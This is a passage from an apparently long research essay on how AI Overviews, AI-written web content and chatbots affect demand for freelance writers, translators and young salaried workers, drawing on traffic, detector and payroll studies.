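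In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and saw AI Overviews on 64.7 percent of questions but only 9.5 percent of other searches. If each AI Overview reduces clicks by 38 percent, pages that answer questions lose about a quarter of their search visits.

Some industry studies report larger losses. Ahrefs' *New Research* reports that the top-ranked page loses 58 percent of its clicks when a summary appears. In the experiment, clicks fell 48 percent, from 0.23 per search to 0.12, when the summary was at the top of the page. According to Fortune (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 8 percent of people who saw a summary clicked an ordinary link, half the rate of those who saw none.

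Such studies compare different searches, and people may click less on the kinds that trigger summaries even without them. The marketing agency Seer Interactive compared different periods and found that ordinary clicks fell 61 percent and clicks on advertisements fell 68 percent. The experiment found no such fall in advertisement clicks, so something other than AI Overviews probably contributed.

Wikipedia lost less search traffic. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used the launch dates for a difference-in-differences comparison, matching about 500,000 English articles with their German versions and about 530,000 with their French versions. It tracked visits from search engines until December 2024, before AI Overviews became standard in the European Union. English articles lost 5.45 percent of these visits relative to German ones and 4.82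 percent relative to French ones. An earlier draft gave 15 percent, a figure that other papers still cite. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole loss fell there, American visits dropped by 12 to 14 percent, close to the average in the experiment.

### What publishers report losing

Individual publishers report much larger losses. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider lost 55 percent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21 percent of its staff. Vox Media, which began selling parts of its business in May 2026, blamed the "decimation of search traffic". Xu and colleagues note that The Planet D, a travel blog, closed after losing 90 percent of its traffic.

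AI Overviews can't explain all of this, because two of the three years in Business Insider's figure came before their launch. News publishers' traffic had already fallen in 2023, and after May 2024 direct visits declined along with search visits, according to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025). AI Overviews don't take clicks from readers who type in a site's address. Failing publishers also get more attention than stable ones. In a survey by the trade body Digital Content Next, the median year-over-year fall in Google visits was 10 percent over eight weeks in mid-2025, and twice as many publishers reported a loss as a gain.

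### Fewer visits, fewer orders

When sites lose search visits, they order less work from writers, as Demand Media did in 2011. They also order less machine-written text, because a topic that draws no visitors isn't worth covering even with AI.

Lower traffic can also make a publisher switch from people to AI. Suppose an affiliate site earns 2 cents per visit. A $10 article by a freelancer would draw 600 visits, while a 5-cent AI article on the same topic ranks lower and would draw only 60:

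| Situation | Profit from the freelancer's article | Profit from the AI article | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI Overviews | $2.00 | $1.15 | Freelancer |
| AI Overviews take 38% of visits | −$2.56 | $0.69 | AI |
| Google removes the site from its results | −$10.00 | −$0.05 | Neither |

If a site replaces a freelancer with a model only because AI Overviews cut its visits by 38 percent, the model's articles are no better than before. The site's accounts would still show money moving from the freelancer to the model, just as they would if the model had become good enough to replace the writer.

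Forbes comes closest to a pure case of derived demand. In December 2025 it ended the contracts of dozens of contributing writers (Brooker, 2025, *Forbes cuts dozens of contributing writers*). Its October traffic was 59 percent lower than a year earlier, and a source told the New York Post that the site had "no plans to use AI" to create content. Forbes called the cuts routine and said it had added more than 200 contributors that year, so traffic may not have been the only reason.

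### Telling lost traffic from replacement by AI

Either cause would reduce the number of writing jobs on a freelance platform, but they should differ in other ways:

| Evidence | If AI replaces writers | If publishers lose visits |
|---|---|---|
| When jobs disappear | After ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | Mostly after Google's changes in 2024 |
| Which text clients stop ordering | Any routine text, including translations and "About Us" pages | Blog posts, how-to articles and reviews |
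| Articles the client publishes | As many or more | Fewer |
| Where jobs disappear | Wherever clients use chatbots | First where AI Overviews appeared, in the United States |

Google's 2024 changes came too late to have caused the first losses. Demirci and colleagues found a 30 percent fall in writing postings in data ending in July 2023, ten months before AI Overviews launched. Google made a smaller change in December 2022, when it extended its system for demoting pages written mainly for search engines to cover all languages. That might have hurt blog writing, but it probably doesn't explain why orders for "About Us" pages fell by more than half.

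The losses of 2025 and 2026 are harder to assign, because by then both causes were at work. Translation offers a rough check, since AI can do much of it but few clients buy it for search traffic. If falling traffic had become a major cause, writing should have started to lose ground to translation faster once AI Overviews appeared. The counts of Upwork postings from before and after their launch give this comparison:

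| Upwork postings | November 2022 to February 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | −33% | −32% |
| Translation | −19% | −20% |
| Writing relative to translation | −17% | −15% |
| The same, per year | −14% | −15% |

Writing declined relative to translation at almost the same yearly rate in both periods, so this comparison shows no sign of a large extra loss from falling search traffic. It could miss such a loss because the two periods come from different counts and Upwork's writing category includes much text that clients don't buy for search. Direct replacement might also have slowed as traffic losses grew, which would hide the extra loss.

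Comparing countries would give a clearer test. From May 2024 until early 2025, Google showed AI Overviews in the United States but not in most of Europe, while ChatGPT was available in both. If orders for English-language blog posts fell faster than orders for German ones in those months, but orders for "About Us" pages fell equally in both languages, lost traffic would be the more likely cause.

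## How much of the web AI now writes

Crawls of the web, in which software copies pages in bulk, show what sites publish, whereas job postings and search traffic show how much writing clients order. Three studies from 2026 ran AI detectors on pages from web archives and attributed 50, 35 and 10 percent of them to AI. All three figures can be right because each study counted different pages. The AI share alone can't show how much work writers have lost, because that also depends on how many articles sites publish in total.

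### What each study counted

The highest figure comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026. The agency took a random sample of 55,400 pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies billions of public pages about once a month. The sample was limited to English articles and lists of at least 100 words, published between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, and generally counted an article as AI-generated if a detector attributed more than half of the text to AI. The AI-generated share of articles was 35.9 percent a year after ChatGPT's release and 48 percent after two years, and it has been about 50 percent since the start of 2025.

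*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that by the first half of 2025, about 35 percent of the web pages it sampled were AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, the study aimed for 10,000 pages that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages, had just saved for the first time, with no more than one page per site. Pangram, an AI-text detector, then classified the longest English paragraph on each page if it had at least 100 words.

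Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, took 10,000 English pages at random, both old and new, from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) with Open Pangram, a free detector from the maker of Pangram, and counted every page that scored at least 0.2. In July 2026, the pages they counted made up 10 percent of all pages and 35 percent of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

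In a larger study from October 2026, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues analyzed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages. After correcting for detector errors, they estimate that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

| Study | Pages counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles and lists | Early 2026 | 50% |
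| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per site | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |

### Why 10, 35 and 50 percent can all be right

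Most of the gap between 10 and 35 percent comes from old pages. If people wrote nearly all pages older than ChatGPT and AI wrote 35 percent of the newer ones, an overall share of 10 percent means about 29 percent of the pages were new (10 ÷ 35). This figure is rough because, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10 to 15 percent of pages in each snapshot carry a date, and those pages may not be typical.

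The gap between 35 and 50 percent is smaller than it looks. Graphite's 50 percent is for articles from a single quarter, while the 35 percent that Bestvater and colleagues found covers everything since late 2022, including months when few publishers used AI. Graphite's estimates average roughly 40 percent over that whole period, if sites published the same number of articles each month.

Dolezal and colleagues found 35 percent in mid-2025, when Graphite's figure was already 50 percent, so timing doesn't explain the gap. They counted AI-assisted text too, which should have raised their figure. But they included pages of every kind, not only articles, and some pages were probably old when the archive first saved them. Their limit of one page per site also matters, because a content farm that posts 53 articles a day counts no more in their sample than a personal blog with one post a year. In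 Graphite's sample, the farm counts once for every article drawn.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 33 percent of English pages contain AI text, compared with 10 percent for Bestvater and colleagues, although both used the Common Crawl archive and much the same detector. Part of the difference comes from two adjustments. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages, which made up about two fifths of what Common Crawl collected. They also allowed for AI text that the detector misses. Without these adjustments, they calculate that the detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of all English pages, which leaves part of the gap unexplained.

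Both studies found far more AI text on commercial sites than on those of universities and governments:

| Type of address | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages in 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The lowest figures are uncertain. The 0.8 percent for government pages comes from about five flagged pages out of 669, and the detector flagged 0.2 to 0.4 percent of such pages even before ChatGPT was released. The gap between .com pages and those of universities and governments is better supported, and most of it remained when Visokay and colleagues compared pages of similar length, language and prominence.

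AI text is less common on prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. In the top group, which includes WordPress.org, Harvard and the Financial Times, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5 percent in the bottom group, which includes hair salons, roofers and personal sites. Newspapers also have a low share. According to Visokay and colleagues, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found AI use in roughly 9 percent of 186,000 articles, mostly at small local papers.

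### Correcting for detector errors

A detector can wrongly flag text that a person wrote, which is a false positive, or miss text that AI wrote, which is a false negative. The share of pages it flags therefore combines correct and incorrect results:

observed share = true share × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the general form of the correction already used for Google's search results:

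true share = (observed share − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

Graphite measured both error rates. Its detectors flagged an average of 1.7 percent of 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT's release, and missed 1.1 percent of 6,000 articles that it generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With these rates, the correction hardly changes an observed share of 50 percent, but it lowers a share of 10 percent by about a seventh:

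(50 − 1.7) ÷ (100 − 1.7 − 1.1) = 49.7%

(10 − 1.7) ÷ (100 − 1.7 − 1.1) = 8.5%

False positives matter more when AI text is rare, because there is more human text to flag by mistake. When a detector flags 10 percent of pages as AI-written, people wrote about one in six of those pages, compared with about one in sixty when it flags 50 percent.

He, Ardi and colleagues (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, reduced the effect of detector errors by scoring 15 pages from each site and judging the site as a whole. Their method mislabeled 0.12 percent of human-written sites. AI text dominated 2.0 percent of the sites in their Common Crawl sample in late 2022 and 20.9 percent in the first seven months of 2026. They call this a lower bound, because their free detector misses much of the text from the newest models.

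Free detectors make more errors in general. On a standard set of test texts, Open Pangram missed 28 percent of fully AI-generated English text, according to Visokay and colleagues. On English pages from before 2022, nearly all of which people must have written, it flagged 4.5 percent. Pew Research Center, which used a different threshold and a different way of extracting text, found only about 1 percent. The correction is much larger with these rates:

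| Detector errors | If the detector flags 50% | If the detector flags 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% false positives, 1.1% missed (Graphite's average) | 49.7% | 8.5% |
| 1% false positives, 28% missed | 69% | 13% |
| 4.5% false positives, 28% missed | 67% | 8% |

The true share behind Pew's 10 percent figure could therefore be about 8 to 13 percent. Researchers accept a weaker detector because the best ones are expensive. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) reports a price of $376 per 1,000 documents for the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. At that price, scoring the 5.1 million pages in the Visokay study would cost about $1.9 million.

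The commercial detectors are very accurate on clear cases. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 caught about 97 percent of fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people. In a smaller test, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts, although a detector that wrongly flags 1.5 percent of human texts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 200.

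These results suggest that some of Graphite's false positives were correct detections. Graphite took its articles from a recent crawl and relied on the dates printed on them, so an article dated 2021 may contain text that the owner rewrote with AI in 2024. Visokay and colleagues avoided this problem by testing pages that Common Crawl had copied before 2022. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged two of 20,100 such pages as AI-written.

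Text that mixes human and AI writing causes more disagreement. Many articles fall into this group because people now use AI to outline, draft or edit, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*. Of the 500 articles that Pangram had flagged in the newspaper study, GPTZero judged 108 to be human. Visokay and colleagues count AI-edited text as AI, and Graphite does the same with articles that GPTZero labels "mixed". Those made up 6.4 percent of Graphite's articles, so leaving them out would lower the three-detector average by about 2 points. However, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that including mixed text raised false positives slightly for GPTZero and much more for Pangram.

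### Why the AI share of new articles stopped rising

Graphite's estimate of the share of articles written by AI was 49.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9 percent in the fourth quarter and 49.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026. With roughly 3,000 articles a quarter, sampling error alone is about 2 points in either direction, so a slight rise or fall could have gone undetected. In an earlier study with a different detector, Graphite dated the start of the plateau to May 2024. The share probably leveled off gradually.

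Graphite suspects that publishers lost interest because AI articles rank poorly in Google. That may be true of businesses that want search traffic, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. An AI article that costs 5 cents needs only about 10 visits to pay for itself, so even a poor ranking can be enough. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) also found no significant sign that AI sites ranked lower in Bing.

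Detection may have become harder. If AI's true share had risen from 50 to 60 percent while the detectors kept reporting 50, they would have to be missing about 18 percent of AI articles:

0.60 × (1 − 0.18) + 0.40 × 0.017 ≈ 0.50

In Graphite's tests, its detectors missed at most 4.9 percent of AI-written articles, the rate for Copyleaks on articles from Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Graphite tested only raw output from three models. Publishers who edit AI drafts or use software to disguise them could escape detection more often, and nobody has measured how many articles in Common Crawl were edited or disguised this way.

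The plateau may have come because the publishers willing to use AI had already adopted it by 2025. The rest would then be holding back because of their standards, their readers or their legal risk. This remains a guess, since neither Graphite nor the other studies followed individual publishers.

The plateau also may not extend beyond articles. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI's share of English pages grew by 6.7 points a year from February 2023 to January 2025 and by 10.8 points a year after that. Old pages make it possible for this share to rise while the share among new articles stays flat:

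yearly rise in AI's share of all pages ≈ fraction of pages that are new or rewritten each year × (AI share of those pages − AI share of existing pages)

If new pages had the same AI share as Graphite's articles, the difference in parentheses would be about 25 points in the earlier period (34 − 9) and about 26 points in the later one (50 − 24). AI's share of all pages should then have kept growing at about the same speed, but it grew 60 percent faster in the later period. Either sites were adding and rewriting pages faster, or AI's share kept rising on pages other than dated articles.

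Both are plausible. About four fifths of the overall increase came from the least connected sites, where a typical page might describe a dog-walking service or a roofing company. Few such pages are dated articles, so Graphite's sample would miss most of them. The pages resemble the "About Us" pages that clients stopped ordering from freelancers soon after ChatGPT's release.

However, the faster growth depends on Visokay and colleagues' assumption that the detector's error rates changed once, when generative AI arrived, and then stayed fixed. In a pilot test that let the false positive rate drift gradually, the late increase became a decline, and the data were not enough to tell which version was correct. Bestvater and colleagues also found faster growth, with the share of .com pages flagged rising from 5.5 percent in early 2025 to 9.4 percent in 2026, but they used the same detector, so their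 result is not an independent check.

### From a share of articles to writers' work

The crawl studies estimate only one term of the identity for human writing work, the share of articles that people wrote. Suppose people used to write 100 articles a month, at one hour each, and AI now writes half of all articles:

| Articles a month now | Written by people | Change in human writing work |
|---|---|---|
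| 80 | 40 | −60% |
| 100 | 50 | −50% |
| 150 | 75 | −25% |
| 200 | 100 | None |
| 300 | 150 | +50% |

An AI share of 50 percent could mean that writers lost half their work, if total output stayed the same, or none, if it doubled. They could also have lost more than half if falling search traffic led publishers to order less of everything.

The time people spend on each article can also change. If AI tools cut it by 40 percent, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment, then in the example where output doubles, people spend 60 hours on the articles they write. If they also spend 12 minutes checking each AI article, that adds 20 hours, for a total of 80. That is a fifth less than before, even though people write as many articles.

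Graphite's data are weak evidence about total output. Its sample has 15,700 articles from the 35 months before ChatGPT's release and 39,700 from the 40 months after, or about 450 and 990 a month. If AI wrote about 40 percent of the later ones, people wrote about 595 of them a month, a third more than before.

That increase may not be real, because a recent crawl misses old articles that their owners have since deleted. The result depends on how likely the crawl was to include an article from before ChatGPT, compared with a newer one:

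| Chance of including an older article, relative to a newer one | Change in total output | Change in articles by people |
|---|---|---|
| The same | +121% | +33% |
| Three quarters | +66% | None |
| Half | +11% | −34% |

Even modest losses of old articles could therefore turn a gain for human writers into a loss. The size of the crawl doesn't solve this problem, since Common Crawl copies only part of the web, about 2.7 billion pages at a time.

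By the end of 2025, the number of writing jobs posted on Upwork was perhaps 46 percent of what it had been before ChatGPT. If all human writing had fallen that far and AI wrote half of all articles, total output would be 0.46 ÷ 0.50, or 92 percent of its earlier level. But thousands of AI content farms opened in those years, some of them posting dozens of articles a day, so total output probably grew, and human writing for the web probably fell by less than Upwork postings did.

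The kinds of sites that use AI text support the same conclusion. He and colleagues found that sites dominated by AI text more often sell goods or services than other sites, and less often belong to individuals or organizations. They also seldom ask readers to subscribe and seem to earn money from single visits. Newspapers, which employ many writers, had a much lower AI share, so the 50 percent figure overstates how much paid writing AI has taken over. AI text on a roofer's website may have replaced work by a freelancer or the roofer, or it may fill a page that nobody would otherwise have written.

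## Whether other occupations followed

A decline in cheap writing work is an early sign for other occupations only if it came first. On freelance platforms it did not, because translation and illustration had lost work before ChatGPT's release, and job posts for coding fell at the same time as those for writing. Losses among salaried employees are smaller and harder to date. They are clearest among Americans in their early twenties, and researchers disagree about how much of that loss AI caused.

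### The order in which work disappeared

This table counts months from December 2022, the first full month in which clients had ChatGPT:

| Work | First measured fall | Where | Months from the fall in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2016–17 | Large online labor market | About 60 to 75 earlier |
| Illustration and other images | From July 2022 | Freelance platform | About 5 earlier |
| Writing | From December 2022 | Freelance platform | 0 |
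| Software | From December 2022 | The same platform | 0 |
| Customer support | Between November 2022 and February 2024 | Upwork | 0 to 14 later |
| Young employees in exposed occupations | Early 2023, or 2024 when researchers compare workers within firms | US payrolls | About 1 later, or 13 to 24 later |

The dates for freelance work are rough because most of these studies compare the periods before and after a product launch. Coding posts could have started to fall some weeks after writing posts without the studies detecting it. A lead long enough to be useful as an early sign would have been visible, and none was. The same chatbot could write both articles and short programs from the day it was released.

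Researchers documented losses in writing first partly because data on freelance markets are easy to get. They can copy freelance postings and profiles from public web pages within weeks, so Liu and colleagues could report losses on a freelance platform in 2023. A comparable payroll study of employees, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first appeared in August 2025, at least 20 months later.

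For software, studies differ even on whether work rose or fell. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that on an online labor platform, work volume and earnings fell in translation but rose in web development after ChatGPT's launch. Demirci and colleagues had found fewer postings for web work. Clients might have posted fewer jobs but completed more of them, or the platforms may have differed.

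Qiao and colleagues explain the two outcomes with a model of Cournot competition, in which sellers choose how much to supply and the total determines the price. In the simplest textbook version, the amount each seller supplies is proportional to a − c. Here a is the most any client would pay for a job, and c is what the job costs the seller in time. ChatGPT lowers a, because clients can do more for themselves, and it lowers c, because freelancers work faster. With made-up numbers:

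| Work | a | c | a − c | Work per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | $100 → $70 | $40 → $30 | 60 → 40 | −33% |
| Web development | $100 → $95 | $40 → $25 | 60 → 70 | +17% |

Cheap text is an extreme case of AI helping the buyer more than the seller, since a client can generate a usable blog post without being able to write one. In 2023, a client who couldn't read code still needed someone to repair a website. A fall in writing work therefore does not predict whether work will rise or fall in a trade where AI helps the seller more than the buyer.

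### Translation since 2016

Translation offers the longest test, because a good machine substitute arrived six years before ChatGPT. Google Translate moved to neural networks in 2016 and 2017. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* treats the change as a natural experiment in a large online labor market, and finds that human translators completed fewer jobs afterwards, both in total and per translator. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, which seems to describe the same research, adds that standardized jobs fell more than creative ones.

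Employers reacted much more slowly. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, concluded in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) that translation apps had not reduced the number of postings. Michigan Public reported in June 2024 that the predicted collapse of translators' jobs had still not happened.

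A slower loss of translation jobs was under way, however. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States after Google released Translate as an app in 2010, and found that translator employment was lower where people used it more. The result held in an instrumental-variable test, which uses only differences in adoption that the local market for translators could not have caused. According to an account of the study published by Convoco, there were about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would otherwise have been. That is roughly 2,000 a year nationwide, easy to miss in an industry whose revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, although that growth was slower than inflation.

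Pay fell as translators moved to correcting machine drafts. Full Stack Economics described this service as about 40 percent cheaper than conventional translation. Clients used the saving to translate more, but they would have to order about 1.67 times as many words (1 ÷ 0.6) to keep total spending the same. According to *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025), there are anecdotal reports of translators leaving the industry as a result, while the industry's technology jobs look healthy.

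Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of Quebec's translators' association in late 2025. Of the 197 who answered the question, 29.4 percent were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. Most respondents were certified, and nearly half had more than 20 years' experience. However, fewer than one in five members started the survey, and unhappy members may have been more likely to take part. Bowker and Rodrigues also note that a company with both in-house and outside translators may cut the outside work first.

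In a survey that AI Sidequest quotes, 26 percent of illustrators and 36 percent of translators said they, too, had lost work to AI.

Translation therefore supports a modest version of the claim that SEO writing was an early sign of AI replacing labor. Freelance translation work fell first. Employers' demand for translators held up for at least two more years, and the damage to salaried jobs after that was gradual. Language models have improved far faster than Google Translate did, so the delay may be shorter for other occupations.

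### Young employees in US payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in each month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into fifths by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with.

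Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace, compared with 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent. The declining jobs include software development and customer support, but the gap remains when the researchers exclude computer occupations and technology firms.

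Much depends on what else the comparison allows for. These estimates compare the most exposed fifth with the least exposed, for ages 22 to 25, at firms that ADP has covered since 2018:

| Difference between occupations that the estimate allows for | Change in employment relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −18% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18% |
| Work from home | −15% |
| Share of college graduates | −9% |
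| All three | −8% (could be chance) |

Controlling for education halves the estimate. If graduates have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the lower figure is better. But AI may hurt graduates because it reproduces what colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as a range.

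The timing is another reason for doubt. During the pandemic, young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed. They lost that lead between mid-2020 and November 2022, at nearly half a point a month. Since then they have lost another 17 points, at about 0.4 points a month, so the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that if this were only a return to normal, the decline should have stopped at the old level, and it didn't. Something else kept widening the gap, but the timing alone isn't enough to show that it was AI.

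After allowing for changes in each firm's overall employment, the same team found in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) that the decline in entry-level employment became notable only in 2024. They attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. If the 2024 date is right, the fall in freelance writing came one to two years before the fall in entry-level employment. Such estimates have since changed as the data improved, so this gap is uncertain too.

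ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only 2 points and could be due to chance, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely, at 21 and 23 points, in professional, information and financial services, which employ many of the people who write, code and handle customers' accounts.

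Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss other studies from 2026, which also disagree. Tucker found a similar pattern by age and industry in US government administrative records. Lambert and Schindler, using professional profiles and job postings, found a much weaker link between AI and junior hiring after accounting for remote work. Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

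### No effect at Danish employers

The payroll studies above compare occupations, so they can't show whether the firms that stopped hiring were the ones using AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) could check this by linking a survey to government records of everyone's pay and hours. The survey, conducted in late 2024, covered 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, marketing professionals, customer support specialists and software developers.

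The study used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't. It found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result held for daily users, for those who said they saved more than an hour a day, and in each of the 11 occupations, though the estimates for single occupations are less precise.

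As in the United States, the number of young people in exposed jobs fell in Denmark, but the firms that had adopted AI did not cause the decline. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can miss an effect that reaches every firm. Suppose each group used to hire 100 juniors a year and now hires 80, because managers everywhere expect AI to do junior work soon. The comparison would show no difference, even though expectations about AI had reduced hiring by 40 juniors a year. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such spillovers are large, because the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in the economy stayed at a fifth, and almost no non-users said that AI had affected their pay.

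The Danish data end in December 2024, so they don't cover the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026. They are still the best evidence that employees did not lose work as freelance writers did in the first two years. They also weaken the case that AI use caused the early American losses, because the same decline appeared in Denmark and was no different between those that adopted AI and those that didn't.

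### Which features carried over

Freelance clients cut short, well-defined jobs first. Payroll records don't list tasks, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues approximated them with data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 10 percent for each additional standard deviation in the use of Claude to complete an occupation's tasks outright. Using Claude as a helper was not associated with such a fall. In China, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that job postings have moved away from easily replaced skills such as documentation and design.

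Employment also adjusted before pay in both settings. ADP firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them, and base salaries barely changed by age or exposure. Content mills kept their rates steady while orders fell. Base salary excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, so the data may miss some pay cuts.

New AI-related work also appeared in both settings. On freelance platforms it took the form of separate jobs, such as building chatbots, while in Denmark it was added to existing jobs. Teachers, for example, now spend time looking for AI-written homework. About 17 percent of chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8 percent of other users. Around 42 percent of those tasks involved producing content with AI, and 26 percent involved fitting the tools into the workplace.

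In other occupations, the losses fell on different people. Top Rated writers on Upwork lost work along with other freelance writers, whereas experienced employees have kept their jobs. This is partly because clients hire freelancers anew for each project. If firms adjust by hiring less, only existing employees are safe, and a freelance copywriter with 300 good reviews is as exposed as a graduate applying for a first job.

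That can't be the full explanation, because ADP firms did not similarly cut hiring of older workers in exposed jobs, and those workers' starting pay rose slightly faster. Workers with experience at a company know its customers, its systems and what has gone wrong before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this tacit knowledge and found that occupations relying on it added experienced staff faster. A platform badge shows that past clients were satisfied, not that a worker has this kind of knowledge.

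### From short articles to whole projects

Until recently, AI was unlikely to replace freelancers on larger projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent did this on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

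A tool that fails more often than it succeeds can still take work from people, because a client can try it first and hire someone only if it fails:

expected cost = AI attempt + checking + (1 − success rate) × freelancer's price

Trying AI first saves money when the success rate exceeds the cost of the attempt and the check, divided by the freelancer's price. Suppose a project costs $500 from a freelancer, and one AI attempt plus a careful check costs $80. The success rate then has to exceed 16 percent:

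| Agent | Success rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | $568 |
| GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | 21% | $475 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $374 |

In this example, AI crossed the threshold within 13 months. The same rule shows why AI replaced cheap writing first. If an employee spends $8 of time checking a $10 article, AI has to succeed more than 80 percent of the time to be worth using. A content farm doesn't check, so almost any success rate is enough. Buyers of larger projects check the work, and some need a specialist to do it. If a specialist's inspection of the code brings the total cost to $250, the threshold rises to 50 percent, which no model in Anthropic's comparison reached.

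The index measures what clients could now do, but few have had time to do it. The payroll data end in June 2026, before Fable 5.2 came out. Spending on large Fiverr projects had stalled by the third quarter, but changes in search may explain that. Postings for writing work fell measurably within eight months of ChatGPT's release. If clients react as fast this time, postings for larger projects should fall measurably by the summer of 2027.

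### Why salaried work changes more slowly

National figures show little sign that other occupations followed. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend.

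Layoff counts are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs because they miss graduates who were never hired and freelancers whose clients dropped them. The ADP gap would also be hard to see in national totals. Of every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Keeping pace would have raised that to 627, but the actual figure was 507, a shortfall of 120. Because this age group is less than a tenth of the sample, the shortfall is at most 1.2 percent of employment, and some of those 120 will have found other work.

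Contracts explain part of the delay. A firm can avoid the cost of dismissals by waiting for employees to leave, but since 2022 workers at ADP firms have been leaving less often. Contracts can't explain the whole delay, though, because Danish firms showed no effect even though they can hire and fire about as easily as American ones.

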